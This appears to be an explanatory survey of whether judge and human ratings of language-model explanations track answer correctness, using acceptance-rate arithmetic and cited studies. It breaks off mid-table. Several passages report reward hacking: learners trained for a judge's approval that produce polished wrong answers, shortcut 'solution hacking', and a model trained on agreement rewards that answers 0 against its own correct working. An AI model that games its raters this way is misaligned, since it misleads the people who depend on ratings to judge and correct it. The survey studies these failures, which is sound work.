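# Whether Rated Explanations Track the Correctness of the Answers They Justify

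## Choices, explanations, ratings and what it means for a rating to track correctness

A language model usually answers a question with some text supporting its answer. People and other language models rate these outputs, and developers use the ratings to compare and train systems. For most tasks, developers have no independent record of which answers were right, so they use the ratings as a substitute. How well this works depends on how often raters approve right answers, how often they approve wrong ones, and whether those frequencies hold once a system has learned to get approval.

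*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer that received a high rating. The question comes from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter; how many did they draw altogether? The answer came from a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, partway through a training run that rewarded it for a second model's approval. It worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The solution reads fluently, and every step before the last sum is correct. The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, scored it 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, high enough to count as acceptance.

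The number 31 is the learner's *choice*, the answer it commits to, and it is wrong regardless of the explanation. The sentences about Peter and Quincy are the *explanation*. An explanation can come before the choice, as a reasoning trace, or after it, as a post-hoc justification. Qwen2.5-7B is the *rater*, and researchers call a model in that role a *judge*. It was a *reference-free* judge because Wang gave it the problem and the proposed solution without the correct answer. The 41 in the answer key is the *gold label*, the independent record used to check both the choice and the rating. The correctness of the choice is a separate matter from whether the explanation's steps are valid and whether the explanation is faithful to what led the model to its choice.

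Gold labels are easy to get in only a few areas, such as mathematics with answer keys, code with tests and reading questions with known answers. Elsewhere, researchers often treat human opinion as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines an answer as correct if human evaluators say it is. That definition is reasonable when the aim is to replace human evaluators with a cheaper model, but it cannot work when the human ratings themselves are being tested.

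Scoring against an answer key can introduce errors too. Wang's scoring program looked for a marked final answer and otherwise took the last number in the text. An audit of 300 answers that the program had marked wrong but the judges had accepted found 17 that were right. One ended with "240 oysters in 2 hours", and the program had read the answer as 2. Twelve of the 17 were among the 50 audited answers from the pairing of learner and judge that produced the wrong sum, so the count of wrongly accepted answers for that pairing is noticeably too high.

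### How a rating becomes a training signal

Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers commonly train a model to predict them. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the model's score for the chosen response above its score for the rejected one. The loss on one pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own and is not the probability that the response is correct. Correctness affects the scores only as far as it influenced the annotators'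 preferences. Some developers train on right-or-wrong labels instead, which gives an *outcome reward model*. Lambert points out that even this kind learns only from the final answer and learns nothing about errors in the reasoning.

In *reinforcement learning*, each response the learner produces receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more probable. When a model of human preferences supplies the reward, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert calls its reward "at best a proxy objective", meaning a measurable score that stands in for the real goal. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge supplies the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a judge vote eight times on each solution and used the share of favourable votes as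 the reward, so six favourable votes gave a reward of 0.75. Their learner first reasoned in a section hidden from the judge, then wrote the solution that the judge read. Wang's judge answered Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct, and Wang turned the weight it gave to Yes over No into a score. Both judges were told to rule on the final answer, but they reached their verdicts by reading an explanation, and the learner received one number for the choice and the explanation together.

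A developer can also use a rater without training the learner. In *best-of-n selection*, the learner writes n responses to the same prompt, the rater scores them, and the reader gets only the one with the highest score. With n = 1, the reader gets an ordinary response. If n = 16 and all sixteen responses are wrong, the reader gets the wrong one that the rater scored highest. Because n is easy to vary, researchers often use best-of-n as a simple substitute for training when they want to study the effects of stronger selection.

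*KL divergence* measures how far such pressure has moved the outputs from where they began. Each response from the changed system has a ratio, its probability under that system divided by its probability under the original. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over those responses. It is zero if nothing has changed, and a value of 1 nat means that a typical response has become about 2.7 times as probable. For best-of-n, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and only about 10 for n = 60,000.

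Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learner that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Wang's runs had no such penalty. KL divergence is a useful measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for comparable progress, and they note that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

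### Measures of tracking

A rating tracks correctness on a given set of outputs if right answers tend to receive higher ratings than wrong ones. The definition specifies the set because the same way of rating can track correctness on one set and not on another. For example, a teacher's impressions of essays may match their quality closely when the writers are twelve-year-olds but hardly at all when they are professional copywriters, even if the teacher reads both groups' essays the same way.

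Suppose a rater reads 100 answers, 20 right and 80 wrong, and accepts 19 of the right ones and 52 of the wrong ones. These figures are invented but close to a real case. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model judge its own answers to the GSM8K test problems before any training on those judgments. About 21% of the answers were right, and the model accepted 72% of all its answers, including 65% of the wrong ones. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without its usual reasoning. With reasoning on, models from the same family got between 76% and 88% right.

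| Measure | Question it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | What share of the right answers does the rater accept? | 19 of 20, or 95% |
| False-positive rate | What share of the wrong answers does it accept? | 52 of 80, or 65% |
| Discrimination | How much more often does it accept a right answer than a wrong one? | 30 points |
| Precision | What share of the accepted answers are right? | 19 of 71, or 27% |
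| AUC | How often does a random right answer outscore a random wrong one, counting ties as half? | 0.65 |
| Matthews correlation | How closely do verdicts and correctness go together over the whole set? | 0.26 |
| Calibration | Of the answers scored 0.8, are about 80% right? | needs graded scores |
| Judge–truth gap | By how much does the share accepted exceed the share that are right? | 51 points |

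The true-positive rate is calculated only from right answers and the false-positive rate only from wrong ones, so neither changes merely because the proportion of right answers does. Discrimination is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. When it is zero, a rater's acceptance gives no information about whether an answer is right. Precision depends heavily on the proportion of right answers. If the same rater judges 100 answers of which 80 are right, and its rates stay the same, it accepts 76 right answers and 13 wrong ones. Its precision rises from 27% to 85%, although it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

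AUC suits raters that give graded scores. It is the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the acceptance threshold moves from strict to lax. A rater that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Since only the order of the scores matters, AUC also works for reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero. The judge that passed the wrong sum was decent by the usual standards. Its AUC on that learner's answers was 0.873 before training began, and when Wang set the threshold so that it accepted 80% of the right answers, it accepted 22% of the wrong ones.

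Matthews correlation condenses the four counts of the example (right and accepted, right and rejected, wrong and accepted, wrong and rejected) into one figure between −1 and 1. Write TP for the right answers accepted, TN for the wrong ones rejected, FP for the wrong ones accepted and FN for the right ones rejected. The formula is then

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

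Putting 19, 28, 52 and 1 in those places gives 480/1,815, or 0.26. Kenton and colleagues chose this measure for their judge because it uses all four counts and is distorted less than simple agreement when one kind of answer is much more common. In this example, the rater agrees with the gold label on 47 answers out of 100, whereas a rater that rejected every answer without reading it would agree on 80. The correlation still depends partly on the mix of right and wrong answers, and would be 0.38 at the same two acceptance rates if 80 answers were right instead of 20.

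A rater is calibrated when its scores match the share of answers that are correct at each score. Wang fitted the judge's scores on answers from untrained learners to behave roughly like probabilities. If they did so perfectly, 18 of every 100 answers scored 0.82 would be wrong, so a single wrong sum among them would not be a calibration failure. A rater can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination, meaning that its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. This happens if it scores every answer 0.2 on a set where 20% are right.

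### The pass rate, and why a positive correlation is not enough

Developers without gold labels see none of the figures in the table. They see the pass rate, the share of answers that the rater accepted, which comes about as follows:

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

Accuracy here means the share of answers that are right. In the example, the sum is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.19 + 0.52 = 0.71. The rater reports 71% accuracy when the true figure is 20%, and most of the 71% comes from wrong answers. The identity follows from the law of total probability and is much older than language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats it as the classical misclassification relationship, and medical statisticians use the same equation for imperfect screening tests. The identity also applies to comparisons between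 two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a win rate from a judge estimates how often the judge prefers a system, not how often people do.

Rearranging gives pass rate = false-positive rate + accuracy × discrimination. With the numbers above, a 10-point improvement in accuracy raises the pass rate by only 3 points, while a 10-point increase in the false-positive rate raises it by 8, even if the answers don't improve. Interpreting a rise in the pass rate therefore requires knowing which term changed. Lee and colleagues make the same point about comparisons between systems, where an apparent advance may reflect only the judge's errors.

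Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates accuracy when accuracy is low and understates it when accuracy is high. The crossing point is FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), where FPR and TPR are the judge's false- and true-positive rates. For a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the crossing point is 75% accuracy. For the lenient rater in the example it is 93%, so this rater overstates the accuracy of almost any system. Using the same identity, Zhou shows that the overstatement can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a rater can overstate accuracy much more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

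The identity can also be solved for accuracy, a correction Rogan and Gladen published in 1978: accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / discrimination. In the example, (0.71 − 0.65)/0.30 recovers the true 20%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the true-positive and false-positive rates by counting how many right and wrong answers the judge accepts in a small set with gold labels. Because the formula divides by discrimination, small errors in these rates can change the estimate a lot when discrimination is low, and accuracy cannot be recovered at all when discrimination is zero. If the labelled set had put the false-positive rate at 68% instead of 65%, the accuracy estimate would have dropped from 20% to 11%.

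The rater in the example tracks correctness by the definition given earlier. It accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so its ratings correlate positively with correctness. Yet 52 of the 71 answers it accepts are wrong. Whether the rating can be relied on depends on the accepted answers, and so also on how common wrong answers were to begin with and how much harm one of them would do. A study that establishes the correlation has not shown that anyone should act on the rating.

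Before rating, the odds that an answer is right are 1 to 4. The rater accepts 95% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5, which changes them only slightly. Rejection multiplies them by 0.05/0.35, or one seventh, which lowers them to 1 to 28. A developer could sensibly use this rater to throw answers out, since 28 of every 29 it rejects are wrong, but its approval is weak evidence that an answer is right. Overall scores such as the Matthews correlation hide this asymmetry, which raters who are generous with fluent work will tend to show.

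### Ordinary outputs and optimised outputs

Writers on this subject often confuse two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether ratings track correctness when nobody has selected the outputs for their ratings or trained the learner to earn high ones. The second is whether ratings still track correctness after the learner has been trained that way.

Wrong answers can win approval even before training. In one of Wang's examples, a 0.5-billion-parameter learner had to find the population of Sun City, which was 12,000. The untrained learner made two attempts, both wrong. A 3-billion-parameter judge scored the first, 7,000, at 0.15 and rejected it, but scored the second, 14,500, at 0.32, above its approval threshold of 0.24. After 22 steps of training for the judge's approval, the learner answered 1,550 in a short, tidy solution that calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550. The judge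 scored it at 0.68. Wang picked these answers by hand as typical cases, so they show that this can happen but don't measure how often.

The two questions can have different answers even when the rater never changes, because true- and false-positive rates are averages over the outputs the rater sees. Suppose the rater accepts clumsy wrong answers half the time and polished ones 95% of the time. If a third of the 80 wrong answers in the earlier example are polished and the rest are clumsy, the overall false-positive rate is 65%, as before. If training then teaches the learner to polish every wrong answer, while it gets just as many problems right, the false-positive rate rises to 95%. That equals the true-positive rate, so discrimination falls to zero, even though the rater would judge any given text the same way as before.

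The arithmetic does not imply that learners must move in this direction. As long as discrimination is positive, getting more problems right also raises the pass rate, so if correctness is the easier route, a learner's ratings would rise because more of its answers are right. Finding out which route training takes requires an experiment with gold labels on the trained learner's own outputs. Kenton and colleagues recompute their judge's Matthews correlation during training and treat a fall in it as the sign of *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy without advancing the goal. Wang sets the acceptance threshold before training and then counts how many wrong answers pass it at each stage.

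Labels gathered before training cannot replace labels gathered after it. Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen correction partly because it tolerates some differences between the labelled answers and the new ones, but it requires the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers to stay the same. In the imagined case, they change. The pass rate after training is 95%, and a developer who corrects it with the old rates computes (0.95 − 0.65)/0.30 and concludes that every answer is right, when the true figure is still 20%.

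## Valid, faithful and persuasive explanations

People may call an explanation good because its reasoning is valid, because it accurately reports how the system got its answer, or because it convinces them. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others, and a high rating may reflect any of them.

An explanation is *valid*, or sound, if its steps are true and together support the conclusion. Logicians use "valid" more weakly, for any argument whose conclusion follows from its premises, even if those premises are false. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what led the system to its choice. It is *persuasive* if it makes a rater more likely to accept the choice, whether or not the choice is right. A competent reader can check validity from the text and the facts. Checking faithfulness requires evidence about the system, and persuasiveness depends on the reader.

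Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is prime. It isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91. A model that has memorised this might answer no and explain that 91 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 90, which a prime never could. That argument is valid, but it isn't how the model got the answer, and it may not convince a reader who doesn't see why it works. Another model might answer yes because 91 is odd and resembles primes in its training data, and give that as its reason. Its explanation is faithful, but it is a bad argument and few readers would accept it. Or the model might answer yes for the same reason but write that 91 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and that larger primes need no checking because 11 squared is already more than 91. Many readers would accept this explanation. The method is correct, but the claim about 7 is false, and the model never did the divisions.

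### Right answers with unsound explanations

Right answers usually come with sound explanations when the problems are easy, and wrong answers often come with unsound ones, like the solution that gave 31 as the sum of 5, 8 and 28. Mismatched cases, such as a right answer with an unsound explanation, matter more for ratings because a rater should judge the explanation and the answer differently.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of how often models reach right answers through wrong steps. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K word problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. For each version, annotators read right-answer solutions to 200 problems alongside reference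 solutions and marked the first major mistake. The *trace error rate* is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step. It excludes solutions with wrong answers because those can already be caught with an answer key.

The two versions got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% for the one trained on answers and 22.3% for the imitator, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so each trace error rate is the midpoint of a wide range. For the version trained on answers, both annotators found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions and at least one did in 31.7%. For the imitator, the figures were 4.8% and 18.0%. Uesato and colleagues' best system, which used a reward model in training and again to choose among its attempts, had a trace error rate of 3.4%.

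In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues expected such mismatches to be rarer in mathematics than elsewhere, since a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the final answer wrong.

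Harder problems leave more room for guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some problems came from olympiads and similar competitions, others from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The study looked for *solution hacking*, where a solution reaches the right answer but replaces the step the problem was meant to test with a shortcut, such as a guess, a search or a half-remembered formula, without properly deriving the answer.

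The same technique can be a hack in one solution and legitimate in another. One model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It named thallium sulfate from memory and checked that the figure fitted, but it didn't calculate the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so its explanation doesn't rule them out. In a similar problem, a model first derived an equation linking the mass of the metal to the mass of the rest of the compound, then tried iron and used the same equation to exclude the alternatives. Ren and colleagues count this solution as clean. In a physics problem, a model got stuck deriving the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It remarked on the lack of time, recalled that the answer is a parabola, added a two-line justification and received full credit.

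To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues first had a model flag suspicious solutions, then sampled 300 solutions, some flagged and some not. Specialists with PhDs labelled these, one per solution, without seeing the flags, and found hacks in 35%. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labels to develop a panel of three models, which then judged the whole collection by majority vote. The panel was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. When one of the three models had written the solution, only the other two judged it, and both had to agree before the panel flagged a hack.

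| Model | Answers that were right | Right answers flagged as hacks | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
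| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The two weakest models have the highest shares of flagged answers, but accuracy explains only part of the pattern. GPT-5.2 got fewer than half as many answers right as GPT-5.5, but the panel flagged about the same share of each model's right answers. Difficulty has a clearer effect. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

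On the labelled sample, the panel agreed with the specialists 75% of the time, missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms, but that doesn't follow for every model. A panel with these error rates understates the share of hacks only where the true share is above about 30%, according to Lee and colleagues' formula for the point at which an imperfect judge switches from overstating to understating. Most of the shares in the table are below 30%. The panel's error rates must also vary between models, because it flagged only 8.2% of Gemini's right answers, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones there too. An earlier version of the audit, which used a single model, did undercount hacks in all three subjects, so undercounting overall remains plausible,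 but the figures for individual models are rough.

A hack can still be a valid explanation. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied sets of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so if the tests and the multiplication are correct, the primes the model found must be the answer. The explanation is valid, even though it shows little skill in number theory. When Ren and colleagues had a model check 109 hacked solutions for wrong steps only, it found none in about 15% of them.

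Ren and colleagues tested whether the models took shortcuts even when they could have written proper derivations. They told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems. Under the strictest instructions, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share that were both right and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined 22.5% of the problems. If they had been able to derive the answers they had reached by shortcuts, the share of right, unflagged answers should have risen. It did rise on competition mathematics under one of the milder instructions, from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could have derived some of the answers they had reached there by shortcuts.

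### Sound reasoning with a wrong answer

A good explanation can also accompany an answer that is marked wrong. True steps that prove a conclusion guarantee that it is true, but outside mathematics most support falls short of proof. A doctor can reason well from the symptoms and still name the wrong disease. The answer key or the problem itself may also be flawed. The specialists who labelled solutions for Ren and colleagues found that about 3% of the sampled problems had wrong reference answers or conditions that nothing could satisfy. Finally, a system may reach one conclusion in its explanation and then give a different final answer.

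Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, documented a system of this last kind. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on science questions without gold labels. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, and the most common final answer was treated as correct. A response received a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 if it didn't. Because the reward depends only on agreement, a model can earn it by giving the same answer to every question.

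After 846 steps of training, the model was giving final answers that contradicted its own correct work. One question asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water for a mole fraction of 0.0348. The model multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole and correctly got 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another question asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance of k times its speed. The model correctly derived τ₀/k, then also answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward.

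Rahman and colleagues print only these two responses, so they don't establish how often the reasoning stayed right while the answer went wrong. But the mechanism is fairly clear. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training put no direct pressure on the answer to follow from the reasoning. Strictly, the text about sucrose is a valid explanation of 68.4 but not of 0. A rater who read only the reasoning would have grounds to approve it, whereas one who compared it with the final answer could see the contradiction without knowing any chemistry.

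The same researchers also had a model judge whether responses during training contained reasoning that supported their final answers. They call this property faithfulness, but a response can have it even if the stated reasoning had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on eight mathematics problems and rewarded for correct answers, learned to answer them very quickly. Many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, far more than for the Qwen models. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that it had memorised the answers.

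### Faithfulness and approval

Researchers usually can't observe directly what led a language model to an answer, so they test for consequences that should follow if its explanation is faithful. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well a reader of the explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model answers that penguins can't fly, its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

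A true explanation can still mislead. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its facts are right, and it implies that pork belly would also be hard to find there. But when the researchers asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered no.

Chen and colleagues measure this with what they call simulation precision, which has nothing to do with the precision of a rater:

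simulation precision = (1/|C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)], summed over the questions x′ in C*.

C* is the set of related questions to which the explanation implies an answer, and |C*| is the number of those questions. For each question x′ in the set, h(x′) is the answer a reader would infer from the explanation, o(x′) is the answer the model gives, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If an explanation implies answers to ten questions and the model gives eight of those answers, the explanation's simulation precision is 80%.

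On yes-or-no questions requiring several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored between 77% and 84% on simulation precision, where random predictions would score about 50%. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in how much explanations revealed about the model when they were written before the answer rather than after it. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, they had a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and simulation precision fell from 83% to 38%.

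Chen and colleagues also had people rate each explanation's *plausibility*, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent it seemed. Among four explanations of each question, the rank correlation between plausibility and simulation precision averaged 0.02. Plausibility ratings are noisy, but different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at about 0.38, so noise probably isn't hiding a strong relation. They conclude that training a model for human approval may not make its explanations a better guide to its behaviour. The models are old now, and the test is indirect, because GPT-4 may have relied on the scarcity of pork when it answered about the sandwich, then failed to apply the same fact to pork belly. Plausibility also isn't quite the same as persuasiveness, since these raters were not deciding whether to accept an answer.

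Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test to longer outputs. They split each explanation into separate points and counted how many appeared in the model's output for a related input. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations scored 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical figures are less reliable because the model that split the explanations did so correctly only 57% of the time, and only 52 of the 90 related medical questions were usable.

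Nobody knows exactly how faithful an explanation of a real model is, so Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used a simulated AI. It sorted curves into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley. The study showed 200 people these curves, each with a heatmap that was supposed to mark the stretch that determined the class. For one group the heatmap marked the correct stretch, and for the others it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more without feedback.

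The group with fully accurate heatmaps predicted 69.0% of the decisions correctly. The other three groups predicted 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants then rated statements about the quality of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood. These ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only in the group with accurate heatmaps. People who collect such ratings for a real system seldom know whether its explanations are fully accurate.

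This analysis was exploratory and concerned heatmaps, not written explanations. The correlation might also vanish because nearly everyone in the groups with the worst heatmaps predicted at close to chance, which left little variation for the ratings to correlate with. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, and only 14 of the 51 people with accurate heatmaps could name the pattern that the system used.

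### From a good explanation to a right answer

Whether a good explanation indicates that the answer is probably right depends on what "good" means. A valid explanation does, provided that the system gives the answer its explanation supports. The answer is then certain if the steps prove it, and likely if they only make it likely. A faithful explanation does not, because it can accurately report bad reasoning. If a model classifies 91 as prime because it resembles other primes, and its explanation states that reason, the explanation is faithful but the answer is wrong. A persuasive explanation is evidence of a right answer only to the extent that the rater accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, which is what the rating was supposed to establish.

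Even though a valid explanation suggests that the answer is right, a flawed explanation doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The model that checked hacked solutions for wrong steps also checked 117 right solutions that involved no shortcuts, and it reported at least one slip in 53% of them. Some of those reports may have been mistaken, but a rater who insisted on flawless explanations would still reject many right answers in order to accept very few wrong ones.

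The inference therefore requires a rating of validity from someone competent to check the steps, and ratings seldom measure validity alone. Annotators who choose the better of two responses can be influenced by anything they like or dislike about them. A judge told to rule on the final answer may check the steps or rely on a general impression of the text. To check the steps, a judge must also be able to do the work. The panel of Ren and colleagues caught 76% of the hacks in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry, where a judge often has to calculate the figures for rival compounds itself.

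A reader who can't or doesn't do that work has to judge by how the text looks. Ren and colleagues found that their first, single-model auditor tended to assess whether a solution looked like a derivation, whereas the specialists checked whether the model had done the essential steps. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The auditor accepted this, but a specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867.

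When steps are easy to check, ratings can follow validity quite closely. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, after each step of a solution, only whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched the final answer's correctness 77% of the time and human annotators' judgements of whether the steps so far were correct 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step in a grade-school problem more easily than it can work out the answer, and warn that this may not hold in other fields.

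## How well people's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones

Most experiments on how people judge a model's explanations use models that weren't trained to win over those particular people. But ChatGPT and similar systems learned partly from human preferences, so they already write in a way that people tend to like. These experiments therefore measure how people respond to fluent explanations that developers haven't tuned to exploit the raters' mistakes.

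### Checking explanations against a source text

Raters do best when they can compare an explanation with the text it relies on. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, studied four language models of GPT-3's generation, all much weaker than today's. The models answered 250 questions from each of three datasets and explained each answer before or after giving it. One dataset had simple puzzles, such as who hangs out with a student when Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle. In Adversarial HotpotQA, the model received two paragraphs containing the facts it needed and two decoys. In e-SNLI, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

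Ye and Durrett call an explanation factual, or grounded, if it agrees with the supplied text, and consistent if the answer follows from it. InstructGPT wrote that the manga *Seito Shokun!* has 64 chapters and answered 64. That explanation is consistent but not factual, because the source gives the number as 24 and the 64 comes from a decoy paragraph about another title. In another case, the model correctly gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808 but named Atzerodt as the older man, a mistake a reader can catch without the source.

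The table gives the results for InstructGPT. The last two columns show how often the property matched correctness, meaning the explanation had the property and the answer was right, or it lacked the property and the answer was wrong.

| Dataset and order | Right answers | Grounded explanations | Consistent explanations | Grounding matches correctness | Consistency matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
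| Puzzles, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Puzzles, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% | 57.2% |
| HotpotQA, explanation first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| HotpotQA, answer first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| e-SNLI, answer first | 62.0% | not scored | 98.8% | not scored | 62.0% |

On e-SNLI, almost every explanation supported its answer, but 38% of the answers were wrong, so accepting only consistent explanations would work no better than accepting all of them. Grounding is a much better guide to correctness in most other rows of the table. The best figure there is 89.6%, and a stronger model, text-davinci-002, reached 95.8% on the same puzzles.

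When InstructGPT wrote its explanations before its HotpotQA answers, it got 155 of the 250 answers right. The explanations were grounded for 152 of the right answers and 47 of the 95 wrong ones. A rater who accepted every answer with a grounded explanation would therefore have a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 49%. A rater who checked only for consistency would accept the same number of right answers but 76 of the wrong ones, which reduces discrimination (the gap between the two rates) from 49 points to 18. Failing the grounding check is more informative than passing it, since 48 of the 51 ungrounded explanations came with wrong answers.

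On the puzzles, when the explanation came first, grounding was no better than consistency at separating right answers from wrong ones. InstructGPT's explanations in that setting often stated facts from the text that didn't support its answer, and a true but irrelevant fact is no evidence that the answer is right. Raters need both properties, but fluent text is often consistent but not often grounded, so most of the signal comes from grounding, which raters have to check against the source.

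These results are close to a best case for raters. The explanations were short and the relevant text was at hand. A program checked the puzzle explanations by fixed rules, and Ye and Durrett judged the others themselves. On the puzzles, they went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers and took the first with a grounded explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

### Readers who cannot check the answer

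Most readers have no such text to compare with an explanation, and they may not be able to work out the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately recreated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE-Bench, which draws on a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but few could solve the problems.

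DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, supplied the answers. Each participant judged eight of them, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it by another model, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

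| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Precision | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 57.9% | 60.4% |
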